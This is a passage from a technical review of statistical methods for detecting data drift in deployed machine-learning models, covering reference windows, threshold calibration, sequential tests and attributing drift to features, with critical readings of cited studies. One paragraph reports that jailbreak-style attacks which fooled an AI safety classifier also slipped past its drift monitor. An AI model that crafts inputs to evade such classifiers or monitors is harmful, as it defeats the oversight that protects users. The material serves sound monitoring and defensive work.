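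The result also depends on having true labels. Pullu and colleagues say the model would supply the label column in deployment, but a fixed model's predictions depend only on the inputs, and the input distribution did not change. Without true labels, no test could have detected any of these 20 drifts.

#### A partial reproduction of *Failing Loudly*

Pullu and colleagues then repeated three methods from *Failing Loudly* to check their software: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and exact MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. The two largest gaps, each about 0.14, were for random projections, and the researchers could not fully explain the one at 1,000 images.

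The replication left out the KS tests on softmax outputs, which had been the best method in the original study. This omission matters for adversarial changes. With 1,000 colour photographs, the KS tests on pixels and projections detected none of these changes and MMD detected 7%, because the changes barely affect individual pixels. The agreement with the published figures is good evidence that the software works, but it is not evidence about whether to track a model's predictions.

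#### Planting drift in 137.5 million rows

The Trendyol table has 137.5 million rows and feeds a live recommendation system. Each row describes a collection of items and its similarity to a "seed" item. Before adding any artificial drift, Pullu and colleagues checked which columns varied. Of 158 numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros, including the user, cart and click columns that would have been natural places to add drift. The other ten were three identifiers, the size of the collection, three similarity scores and three counts of matching items.

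The table had no outcome column, so they made one. Rule A labels a row positive if its image similarity is above zero (22% of rows), and rule B does so if its text similarity is above zero (45%). The rules disagree on 57% of rows. The planted drift switched some rows from rule A to rule B without changing any inputs. Once the drift was complete, 45% of rows effectively followed rule B in the strong version and 2.5% in the weak version. They tried each version as a sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change, which made eight scenarios.

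They divided the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample, using the ten columns and the label. For MMD with random Fourier features and for sliced Wasserstein, the reference had 100,000 rows. These are the results for strong drift:

| Drift | MMD with random features: correlation with true drift | Drifted buckets detected | Clean buckets flagged | Sliced Wasserstein: correlation | Drifted buckets detected | Clean buckets flagged |
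|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.948 | 95.2% | 3.4% | 0.844 | 95.2% | 10.3% |
| Gradual | 0.944 | 71.4% | 3.4% | 0.844 | 76.2% | 6.9% |
| Incremental | 0.942 | 71.4% | 3.4% | 0.820 | 76.2% | 10.3% |
| Recurring | 0.926 | 83.3% | 2.6% | 0.767 | 83.3% | 13.2% |
| Average | 0.940 | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0.819 | 82.7% | 10.2% |

MMD took 2.7 seconds per bucket, so a kernel test is practical on a table of this size. The detection rates are less certain, because each comes from a single run with at most 21 drifted buckets. The 95% interval for the 71.4% detection rate is 50% to 86%.

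The result also doesn't show that a joint test was necessary. Strong drift raised the share of positive labels from 22% to 32%, which a test on the label column alone would have detected easily. Because the original label followed rule A exactly, comparing each label with the rule would have found the drift at the first changed row, but real outcomes don't follow their inputs so exactly.

#### The spike at position 25

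At position 25, before the drift began, MMD rose to about 20 times its average for clean buckets in all eight scenarios. The collections in that bucket were 19% larger than in the reference data, their similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, and 19.1% of their labels were positive instead of 21.9%. The neighbouring buckets differed from the reference by less than 2% on every feature. Pullu and colleagues reasonably say that the test detected a real difference in the data.

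The main text attributes the spike to daytime traffic patterns, while an appendix suggests an unusual batch or category of collections. The second explanation is more plausible because the procedure sorts rows by a hashed identifier, not by time. This also means the buckets aren't in chronological order, so the study can't show how well the tests work on streams with daily cycles or autocorrelation.

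This one bucket affects most of the headline numbers. A rate of 3.4% is one clean bucket out of 29, and 2.6% is one out of 38, so the 3.2% average is almost certainly position 25 counted four times. The spike also largely determined the alarm threshold, which Pullu and colleagues set at the 99th percentile of the 29 clean buckets in the sudden strong scenario, rounded up to 0.003. Their published averages imply that the other 28 buckets were typically about 0.00006, a fiftieth of the threshold. They acknowledge that the false positive rate is partly in-sample. The other scenarios barely test the threshold on new data, since the rows before the drift are the same in all of them.

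#### Why weak drift went undetected

In the weak scenarios, MMD detected none of the drifted buckets, and sliced Wasserstein flagged 10% to 17% of them, about the same rate at which it flagged clean ones. Pullu and colleagues report that 0.29% to 0.57% of labels flipped in these scenarios, but those figures are averages over the whole table, including the part before the drift. In fully drifted buckets, about 1.4% of labels flipped, compared with 26% in the strong scenarios.

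The weaker drift had one-eighteenth as large a share of rows following rule B as the strong drift. The drift's contribution to the squared MMD grows with the square of that share, so it was 324 times smaller. One odd bucket also dominated the threshold, so a complete miss is unsurprising. Pullu and colleagues rightly call it a failure of this configuration and not a fundamental limit, and they didn't test any intermediate strengths.

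A test on the label column alone might have done better. The weak drift raises the share of positive labels by about 0.6 percentage points. If the rows were independent, a test of two proportions at the 5% level would detect that increase about 99% of the time with these sample sizes. But position 25 differed from the reference by 2.8 points without any planted drift, so the test would also have raised alarms about ordinary variation between buckets.

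#### The tests that fired everywhere

Per-feature KS tests with the Bonferroni correction raised an alarm in every bucket, drifted or not. Pullu and colleagues trace this to two identifier columns, one for the seed item, with about 5.9 million distinct values, and one for the owner, with about 183,000. These columns had a KS distance of about 0.20 with or without drift, while the label's was about 0.06. The monitor raises an alarm if any column crosses its threshold, so the identifiers alone were enough to trigger one in every bucket.

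Sampling may also have contributed to this result. The study compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and such samples can contain different ranges of identifiers even without drift. Pullu and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the identifiers or with matched samples, so they can't separate the two causes. After the correction, the critical value for these sample sizes is about 0.02. The label's distance of 0.06 was well above that, so the KS tests might have detected the strong drift if the other columns hadn't raised alarms.

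Exact MMD and KS tests on random projections also raised alarms almost everywhere. Both used small samples from the start of the reference table and of each bucket, and neither had a threshold calibrated on clean buckets. The study therefore doesn't show that random Fourier features are better than exact MMD, because the two versions also differed in their samples and thresholds.

### Consequences for choosing columns

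The clearest lesson comes from the identifiers, which Pullu and colleagues kept on purpose, reasoning that production tables usually contain such columns and a monitor should cope with them. The KS results are a good reason to leave identifiers out of the distribution tests, as recommended earlier.

Constant columns add nothing to a joint test, and they can't be standardized because their standard deviation is zero. They are still worth monitoring separately, because the best-documented drift in Electricity began when three constant columns started to vary. A rule that raises an alarm when a constant column takes a new value takes almost no computation.

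If outcomes are available, the team should test them on their own as well as jointly with the inputs. An alarm from the joint test could come from a change in the inputs, in the overall rate of the outcome, or in the relationship between the two. Separate tests of the inputs and the outcome help distinguish these causes.

For the remaining columns, a team can measure how much each one normally varies by comparing pairs of past periods that it considers normal, in their original order and with the sampling method it will use in production. In Trendyol's data, the label's share moved almost five times as far in one ordinary bucket as it did under the weak planted drift. When a column varies that much in normal operation, more rows won't make a small drift easier to recognise, but tracking the column within more uniform groups, such as one region or product type, may work better.

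## Setting the reference window and the alarm threshold

Suppose a lender tests this December's applications for drift. They may differ from the training data, differ slightly from November's applications, and resemble last December's. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on which of these the lender uses as the reference and how large a difference the lender tolerates.

### Which period represents normal conditions

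**Training data** are the natural reference for checking whether the model still receives the kind of data it learned from. The comparison includes every change since training, however slow, and any differences already present at launch. If the lender trained on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers, but only 5% of real applicants default, live applications will differ from the training data every week.

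**A recent validated period** is one for which outcomes have arrived and the model performed acceptably. Using it as the reference removes the differences that existed at launch and catches changes since that period. It hides any drift between training and the validated period, but the model still performed acceptably despite that drift. Because outcomes take time to arrive, the reference can't be fully current. If cardholders have three months to dispute a transaction, the newest validated period is at least three months old and may belong to another season.

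Comparing against **the same season last year** removes the yearly cycle, so the Christmas rush doesn't trigger an alarm. But a year of harmless growth will still appear as drift, and any fault that was also present last year will be hidden. Movable holidays also need care, because the same calendar week can be a holiday in one year and not in the other. Easter, for example, fell on 20 April in 2025 and on 5 April in 2026.

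### Fixed, growing and sliding references

A fixed reference stays the same until someone resets it, while a sliding reference moves forward with the stream, so slow drift becomes part of it. In the earlier example of a new region whose share of customers grows by half a percentage point a week, a test against the previous week has only about a 7% chance of raising an alarm. Against a fixed reference from the first week, the chance is about 86% after eight weeks and 97% after ten. A sliding reference from eight weeks earlier would also work, with a 72% to 86% chance of an alarm each week over the year. The right gap depends on how fast the data drifts, and *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) warns that a badly chosen gap can miss some drifts.

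A sliding reference also absorbs sudden drift. Suppose it covers the four weeks before the current one, and a fault makes a column's mean jump. The monitor shows the full jump in the first week, three-quarters of it in the second, half in the third and a quarter in the fourth. In the fifth week it shows no difference, even though the mean is still at its new level. If the team then repairs the fault, the repair raises an alarm because the reference now consists of faulty rows. A sliding reference suits a team that wants to hear about new events and can respond to each one promptly. It can't show whether the model is still operating under the conditions in which it was validated.

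A growing reference keeps its starting point and adds each new row. Kuang and Xia point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) that drifted rows then enter the reference and weaken later evidence, especially if the change comes early. If 1,000 drifted rows join 1,000 normal ones, the measured difference in means between the reference and new drifted rows halves. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the same problem.

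When the reference window is fixed, its sampling errors affect every comparison. With 1,000 rows in each window, half the variance of each difference in means comes from the reference. Successive results therefore have a correlation of 0.5, and false alarms tend to come in runs. Increasing the reference to 10,000 rows lowers the correlation to 0.09.

The size of a fixed reference also limits what the monitor can ever detect. Kuang and Xia consider tests that make no assumption about the shape of the distribution and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If normally distributed data shift by μ standard deviations, the probability that such a test ever detects it is at most

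Φ(√n · μ − 1.645)

where n is the number of reference rows and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the limit is 26% with 100 reference rows and 94% with 1,000, even if the stream continues forever.

### Window length

In a constructed example, a fault shifts a column's mean by 0.1 standard deviations for six hours. The column receives 1,000 independent rows an hour, and the reference window is large enough that its error is negligible.

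| Current window | Expected difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| One hour during the fault | 3.2 |
| Exactly the six hours of the fault | 7.7 |
| The whole day | 3.9 |
| The whole week | 1.5 |

A window works best when it is about as long as the drift. If the drift is permanent, a longer window is always more sensitive, but it takes longer to fill with new rows. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that large windows may miss rapid drifts and small ones may miss gradual ones. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* adds that small windows can cause false alarms. Small windows do have this problem with fixed cut-offs such as a PSI of 0.25, but a test with correct p-values has the same false positive rate at any window length.

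Some monitors adjust the window length automatically. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) describes one that lengthens its windows when the recorded cases are more varied. On logs of 5,000 to 10,000 cases, it was more accurate than fixed windows and detected drifts sooner. For tabular data, it is simpler to run a short and a long window side by side and divide the allowed false alarms between them.

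Hinder and colleagues note that a badly placed boundary between the windows can also hide drift, because both windows may then contain the same mixture of old and new data. They cite theoretical work suggesting that this rarely causes problems in practice.

### Calibrating on periods believed normal

Textbook critical values assume independent rows and a single test. A team can avoid both assumptions by replaying old data:

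1. Choose past periods that seem normal, such as 50 separate weeks.
2. Run the whole monitor on each week in its original order, with the window lengths and sampling it will use in production.
3. Record the highest drift score in each week.
4. Set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of these maximum scores.

Using the maximum accounts for the monitor checking its score many times a week. The threshold is then meant to give a 5% chance of any false alarm per week.

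Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, calibrated monitors in this way for four classifiers that score how harmful a chatbot prompt is. Each monitor used a KS test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference of the same size. The threshold was the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 streams without drift. Each stream with drift consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions).

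In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift and raised none on a paired stream without drift. The other 106 runs had false alarms, before the shift or on the paired stream, but no run missed the shift. The longer window produced slightly fewer false alarms than the shorter one, but its average delay was 45.6 prompts rather than 39.7.

False alarm rates varied from 2.0% to 9.5% between classifiers. The small number of calibration streams may be enough to explain this. The 97th percentile of 50 values is close to the second highest, and a threshold set at the second highest of 50 independent maxima has an actual false alarm rate with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 11%. Leong acknowledges this noise but didn't test whether it caused the spread. A lender that calibrates on a year of weekly data would have similar uncertainty.

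The detection rate is weak evidence about accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so the scores changed largely because the mix of harmful and harmless prompts changed, and Leong says the benchmark doesn't measure a loss of accuracy. The calibration and control streams also shared a pool of prompts. In a separate test with 22 attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers, that classifier's monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs because most of the attacks scored like harmless prompts.

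A monitor calibrated on a single source of harmless prompts had a false alarm rate of 4.3%, which rose to 23.4% when the traffic also included general conversation, code and creative writing. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. In a separate experiment, in which 30% of the prompts gradually became shifted ones, the KS test detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500.

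The calibration periods should include all the ordinary variation expected while the monitor is running, but no real faults. A single odd period can dominate the threshold, as one did in Trendyol's data. If a past week has a high score, the team should investigate it and exclude it only if the cause should have raised an alarm.

### Correlated rows and matched samples

A team without enough normal periods can use a permutation test. If neighbouring rows are correlated, the test should shuffle whole blocks, such as days, so that the shuffled samples keep the correlation within each block. The blocks need to be longer than the correlation lasts, and there must be enough of them. With four reference days and one current day, only five arrangements exist, so the p-value can't fall below 0.2 and the test can never raise an alarm at the 5% level. With one current day, the p-value can reach 0.05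 only if there are at least 19 reference days.

If weekdays differ, the team should swap Mondays only with Mondays, Tuesdays only with Tuesdays, and so on. With one reference week and one current week, this gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Swapping the two entire windows doesn't change the MMD, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016.

The two windows should also cover comparable conditions. Suppose 60% of weekday orders and 80% of weekend orders come from phones. If every day has equally many orders, the average over a whole week is about 66%, and a large enough sample from any single day will differ from it. The team can fix this with matched sampling, drawing reference rows so that each day of the week has the same share in both windows. The monitor then compares a Saturday window with past Saturdays. The same method works for hours, regions or product types.

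### Context-aware detection

Matched sampling becomes difficult when the conditions involve many variables or change continuously. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) proposes a test that accounts for such conditions directly. In its example, a model classifies wildlife photographs taken by day and by night. A night batch may contain only wolves and owls without raising an alarm, but a daytime batch shouldn't contain any owls.

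The user chooses a context C, such as the time of day or membership of a subpopulation. The null hypothesis is that P(X|C) is the same in both windows for every context that occurs in the current one. The recommended version of the test works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the current rows, say a quarter, and note their contexts.
2. For each of these contexts, compute an MMD from the remaining rows that gives most weight to rows with similar contexts.
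3. Average the results.
4. To obtain a p-value, train a classifier to predict from the context alone whether a row is current. Reassign rows to the two windows at random with the predicted probabilities, recompute the average, and repeat.

An ordinary shuffle would break the permitted link between context and window, which step 4 preserves.

In simulations where the range of contexts narrowed but nothing else changed, ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms, while the new test's false positive rate did not rise. Matched sampling also did well in these simulations, but not when the context was an image classifier's predictions for six broad classes, because matching then required a density estimate in six dimensions. The new test was also more powerful than matched sampling, because even after matching, an ordinary MMD compares day images with night images, which adds noise.

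Cobb and Van Looveren want the detector to be "completely insensitive" to changes that the context explains, but some of those changes may be harmful. By the chain rule, total drift is the drift of the context plus the drift of the inputs given the context, and their test responds only to the second part. In the earlier lending example, the default rate rose because more applicants came through brokers. A test with the sales channel as its context would not detect that change. In example (a), where the phone and the purchase more often agree on location, a test conditional on the model's prediction would detect no drift, because the prediction contains all the evidence of it.

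A team can reduce this risk by conditioning only on variables whose changes it considers harmless, and by testing the context separately if it isn't sure they are harmless. Contexts that never occur in the reference need a separate rule, because the test has nothing to compare them with. This is why the hour of the day can serve as a context but the calendar date can't, since new dates never occur in the reference.

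### How many false alarms to expect

A monitor that tests 50 features every hour runs 1,200 tests a day. At the 5% level, it will raise an average of 1,200 × 0.05 = 60 false alarms a day if nothing drifts. Correlation between the features doesn't change this average, but it makes the alarms cluster. A Bonferroni correction across the 50 features lowers the level of each test to 0.001 and the average to 1.2 false alarms a day, but it also reduces power, as described earlier.

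Even 1.2 false alarms a day is probably too many for people to keep investigating. If the team also corrects for the 24 hours, the level falls to about 0.00004 and false alarms fall to an average of one every 20 days. A permutation test would then need at least 24,000 shuffles, because the smallest p-value it can produce with 1,000 is about 0.001.

Testing each feature once a day at the 0.001 level also gives one false alarm every 20 days, and each test has 24 times as many rows. Sudden faults would take longer to detect, so the validity checks should still run every hour.

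The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k · 0.05/m, and flags the k features with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.0036 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, so the procedure flags four features, while Bonferroni flags only one. The extra flags are useful when several features have drifted and the team wants to know which. But if nothing has drifted, every alarm is false, so a 5% false discovery rate still means false alarms in up to 5% of hourly checks, or 1.2 a day.

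The procedure is valid for independent features and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version, which is valid under any dependence, divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5.

### *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over 30 simulated days using Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 usable rows. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference distribution, so any alarm was false. In a second experiment, everyone's age gradually rose by 5 to 20 years over ten days.

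The detectors were PSI with a cut-off of 0.2, KS tests, MMD, a domain classifier and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two densities directly. The table shows averages over five random seeds, and its last two columns show the share of drift days with an alarm for batches of 200 rows.

| Detector | False alarm days, 50 rows | 100 rows | 150 rows | 200 rows | 500 rows | Age +5 years detected | Age +20 years detected |
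|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 40% | 84% |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 46% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Singh recommends KS tests as the default for tabular data and PSI only for batches of more than about 200 rows. According to the study, MMD needs a carefully chosen kernel, and the domain classifier suits teams whose priority is avoiding false alarms.

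The warning about PSI in small batches agrees with the theory, but 200 rows is not a general limit. For 14 independent columns with ten bins each, the chi-square approximation predicts alarms on about 7 of 30 days at 100 rows, but alarms were measured on 29. Rare categories and empty bins may explain the difference. If so, the safe batch size depends on the table.

The low rates for the other tests are harder to interpret. Across all ten batch sizes, MMD raised 9 alarms in 1,500 tests, whereas a test at the stated 5% level would average 75. Fourteen uncorrected KS tests would raise at least one alarm on about half of all days, but the study recorded alarms on fewer than one day in 30. The published tables also give identical results with and without the Bonferroni correction, although the text says the correction greatly reduced false alarms. One possible explanation is that the "standard"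 runs already included a correction. The stated corrected level of 0.007 is also wrong, since 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

Because only age drifted, the experiment favoured per-feature tests. Scaling may also explain why MMD failed completely. The dataset includes a survey weight with values in the hundreds of thousands, and the listed preprocessing steps don't include rescaling, so this column could have outweighed age in the distances between rows. The random daily batches also lacked the cycles and correlated rows that live data often has, so a live monitor with the same settings would probably raise more false alarms.

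### Tests that stay valid under repeated looks

Some monitors test all the data collected since launch and repeat the test as more arrive. Each repeat increases the overall chance of a false alarm. With a test at the 5% level after each equal batch, that chance is about 19% after ten batches and about 32% after 50. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* explains, ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

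A sequential test can be checked any number of times, and many of these tests work like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair if there is no drift. In that case its expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that its wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one on a stream without drift.

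Kuang and Xia derive fair odds for a fixed reference. Its n values divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. Without drift, the t-th new value falls in interval j with probability

(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier new values in that interval. With three reference values, the first new value is equally likely to fall in any of four intervals. If it falls in the top one, the probability that the next value does too rises from 1/4 to 2/5, because the first result suggests that the interval contains a large share of the distribution. A monitor that bets 60% of its wealth on the top interval multiplies its wealth by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if it is right.

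They tested this on artificially corrupted images, monitoring an image classifier's uncertainty. With 50 reference images and the strongest corruption, their test reached an 80% detection rate after 20 images, while an earlier sequential test with a fixed reference needed 94. This version of their test bets on values moving up or down. In simulations, it almost never detected changes in spread alone, while a version that bets on values moving towards or away from the middle almost always did.

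To monitor 50 columns, a team can run one such test per column and raise an alarm when any column's wealth reaches 50 × 20 = 1,000. The team then has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm over the entire deployment, instead of 1.2 false alarms a day.

The guarantee requires independent rows from an unchanging distribution, so daily cycles and correlated rows still invalidate it. Tests with this guarantee can also be slower to detect drift. When Leong gave two tests the same 500 reference scores, the average delay was 27.5 prompts for a KS test and 35.7 for a different betting test. A long period before the drift begins can slow detection further, a problem that *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* addresses. When outcomes are available, the same approach can track the model's errors directly, as in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025).

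## Finding the features behind an alarm and judging the harm

After an alarm, a team needs to know which columns triggered it and whether the model's decisions have become worse. These questions need separate answers because a fault can scramble a column that the model hardly uses, while the swap of return rates in example (b) ruined a model without changing any input.

### Why the largest change may not be the source

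A joint test gives one score for the whole table, so it doesn't show which columns changed. Per-feature tests do, but the column that changed most can be a misleading place to start because correlated columns move together.

In a constructed example, a lender records each applicant's monthly card payments, car payments and total debt payments. Card and car payments are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $100. The total also includes other debts, with a standard deviation of $50, so the total's standard deviation is $150. Average card and car payments then each rise by $50.

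| Column | Shift in standard deviations | KS distance | Shift among applicants with the same values in the other two columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Car payments | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Total debt payments | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0 |

The total comes first in the marginal ranking, even though it still equals card payments plus car payments plus the same other debts as before. The last column of the table gives the right answer. Among applicants with the same total and the same car payments, card payments are now $10 higher on average, with a standard deviation of about $45. Among applicants with the same card and car payments, the total hasn't changed.

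Getting the right answer also takes more data, because detecting a shift of 0.22 standard deviations requires five times as many rows as detecting one of 0.50. If there were no other debts, any two columns would determine the third, and no amount of data could show which of the three had started the drift.

### Drift-inducing and faithfully drifting features

Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020), in *Analysis of Drifting Features*, turn this idea into a definition. In their example, heating a closed cylinder of gas raises the temperature and therefore the pressure, but the relationship between the two stays the same. Temperature is a drift-inducing feature, and pressure is a faithfully drifting one.

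Formally, a set of features S is drift-inducing if the distribution of all other features given S stays the same over time. This is the earlier criterion for leaving features out of a monitor without losing divergence, so a set that explains a drift is also sufficient for detecting it. The set of all features always meets this definition, so the useful sets are the minimal ones, which no longer meet it if any feature is removed. A feature is drift-inducing if it belongs to at least one minimal set. It is faithfully drifting if it drifts, alone or given some other features, but belongs to no minimal set. In the payments example, the only minimal set is card and car payments.

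If every combination of values has a positive probability density, there is exactly one minimal set. It contains the features that help predict when a row arrived even if all the other features are known. Faithfully drifting features help with that prediction only when some of the others are missing. Exact copies violate the density condition. If monthly and annual income both drift, either can replace the other in a minimal set, and the data can't show which one is responsible.

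A feature can meet the definition of "drift-inducing" without causing the drift. When a drift breaks the link between two features, both usually count as drift-inducing, even if only one of them has a fault, as in example (a).

Hinder and colleagues tried two detection procedures. The first uses independence tests to collect every feature that depends on arrival time, then every feature that depends on one of those, and so on. It counts all of these as drifting, then uses a conditional independence test to separate the drift-inducing ones from the rest. The second trains a random forest to predict arrival time and classifies the features by their relevance to its predictions.

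They tested both on six sets of simulated data with 25 features and 10,000 rows each. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the six:

| Type of feature | Independence tests | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Not drifting | 0.98–1.00 | 0.58–0.88 |
| Faithfully drifting | 0.82–0.91 | 0–0.65 |
| Drift-inducing | 0.46–0.81 | 0.52–0.84 |
| Average running time | 86–128 seconds | 17–20 seconds |

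The independence tests rarely misclassified stable features as drifting, which saves a team much of the search. They were less reliable at finding the source among the drifting features. In four of the six datasets, the forest almost never identified a faithfully drifting feature, with F1 scores of 0.02 or less. On the Electricity data, where the correct classification of the original features is unknown, both procedures correctly classed two added columns of noise as stable.

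### Testing each feature given the others

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, run one conditional test per feature. The null hypothesis for feature j is that, for any values of the other features, its conditional distribution is the same in both windows. Their motivating case is an attacker who controls one sensor and replays an old recording. The sensor's histogram looks normal, but its readings no longer have the usual relationship to those of neighbouring sensors.

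The difficulty is estimating the conditional distribution, because hardly any two rows agree on all the other features. Kulinski and colleagues compare three methods:

- Nearest neighbours. For a given row, find the rows in each window that are closest to it on all features except j, and compare their values of j with a KS statistic.
- A fitted normal distribution. Fit one to each window, calculate the conditional distribution of j from it, draw samples and compare them with a KS statistic.
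- A score statistic. Fit a density to each window and compare the derivatives of the two log densities with respect to feature j.

The score method is fast because the joint density and the conditional density of feature j differ only by a factor that doesn't involve j. Their log derivatives with respect to j are therefore equal, and one calculation covers every feature. Each feature's statistic is the average squared difference between the two windows' derivatives. Each feature's threshold comes from a bootstrap, with a Bonferroni correction across features. If any feature exceeds its threshold, the method attributes the shift to the one with the largest statistic.

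The main experiment used 25 simulated sensors linked in four patterns, and the attack shuffled one sensor's readings. Precision is the share of alarms that identified the attacked sensor, and recall is the share of attacks in which the method raised an alarm and identified the attacked sensor.

| Mutual information between the attacked sensor and the rest | Score: precision, recall | Nearest neighbours: precision, recall | Per-feature KS: recall |
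|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.65, 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.92, 0.86 | 0.61, 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.87, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.61, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.36 | 0 |

If the unit is the nat, mutual information of 0.2 means that on a normal scale the other sensors explain about a third of the attacked sensor's variance, and 0.01 means about 2%. So the conditional test works well when the links between features are moderate and poorly when they are weak. The score method took 0.04 seconds per test, compared with 2.2 seconds for nearest neighbours. Finding several attacked sensors was harder. With three attacked sensors and mutual information of 0.2, the score method's precision was between 0.44 and 0.74, even though it was given the number of attacked sensors.

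The results on real data are much worse. Kulinski and colleagues used household energy readings, gas sensors and daily COVID-19 deaths in ten US states. With the rows in their original order, the ordinary bootstrap led to an alarm in every comparison, whether or not there was an attack. A bootstrap that resamples continuous stretches of past data allows for natural changes over time, but it raised the threshold so much that the score method detected only 9%, 2% and 0% of the attacks. After the researchers shuffled the rows, the same method detected 96%, 100% and 83%. Matched windows are therefore at least as important for locating the source of a drift as for detecting it.

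### Removing features until the drift disappears

Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, look for the smallest set of features whose removal leaves no drift in the data. Their method can identify different features than a conditional test does. The table below compares the two methods on the payments example and on the earlier record-matching error that assigned each applicant's debt payments to someone else. It assumes ideal data and that debt was directly related to both income and credit score.

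| Method | Card and car payments rise | Debt payments go to the wrong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Per-feature tests | all three columns, the total first | none |
| Conditional tests | card and car payments | debt, income and credit score |
| Smallest set to remove | all three columns | debt payments |

The conditional test works better when a change spreads from one column to others. Removal works better when a fault damages only one column, because conditional tests also flag the columns that used to be related to it. If a team runs both, and the conditional tests flag several columns but removal picks out only one of them, that column is probably broken.

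The procedure, called DataFix, trains a random forest as a domain classifier and estimates the total variation distance from its accuracy. It then removes the features the forest relied on most and trains a new forest on the rest. It stops when the estimated distance is 0.02 or less, when half the features are gone, or when a round removes nothing. Finally, it finds the bend in the curve of remaining drift against features removed, and treats the features removed after the bend as not having drifted.

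Barrabés and colleagues damaged 5%, 10% or 25% of the columns in datasets with 8 to 198,473 features. They used ten kinds of damage, such as added noise, reversed values and shuffling. DataFix located the damaged columns more accurately than the conditional tests, even when those tests were given the number of damaged columns. Methods that score one column at a time failed completely when the damage changed only how columns vary together.

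The success with shuffled columns is a little surprising, since a random forest did badly on pure dependence changes in the earlier controlled comparison. Real tables may be easier because a damaged column often has many correlated partners, which gives the trees more chances to find the change. The trial also suits DataFix's definition, because the researchers altered some columns and left the rest untouched. Kulinski and colleagues did the same with their sensors, so neither study shows how well its method separates the column where a shift starts from the columns that change as a result.

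DataFix can also replace the damaged values with plausible ones until a classifier can no longer tell the windows apart. This may help when a sensor is faulty, but if the customers have really changed, it would overwrite correct data.

### Attributing a change in predictions

The methods so far ignore the model. Shanbhag and colleagues instead ask which features changed the predictions. Their method, GroupShapley, uses the same averaging formula as SHAP but defines v(S) as the difference between two sets of predictions:

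v(S) = D( predictions with the features in S from the current rows and the rest from the reference rows, predictions on the reference rows )

D can be any measure of distance between two sets of numbers, such as the difference in means. The attributions of all features add up to the total change in D.

The method can handle changes in the dependence between features. In example (a), the share of flagged purchases falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Pairing current values of one feature at random with reference values of the other leaves the share at 0.50, so neither feature changes it alone. Replacing both lowers the share by 0.30, and the method attributes half of that change, or −0.15, to each feature.

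In the researchers' case study, a formula predicts salaries from five features. On the second of three days, a bug changes the spelling of "Springfield" to lower case, and the model treats all applicants as living in Centerville. Springfield adds $20,000 to a predicted salary and accounts for 70% of applicants, so the average prediction should fall by about $14,000. GroupShapley correctly attributed the change to location. The feature importances of a domain classifier also pointed to location, until the researchers added a drift in years of experience. The importances then pointed to experience, although its drift hardly affected the predicted salaries because each year adds only $100. The example is artificial, and some of the researchers worked for Fiddler Labs, a company that sells model monitoring.

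A signed measure is a safer choice of D for diagnosis, because an unsigned one can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model computes x + y − z, and x, y and z go from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the prediction stays at 0. With the difference in means, the attributions are 1, 2 and −3, which shows all three changes. With the Wasserstein distance, all three attributions are zero.

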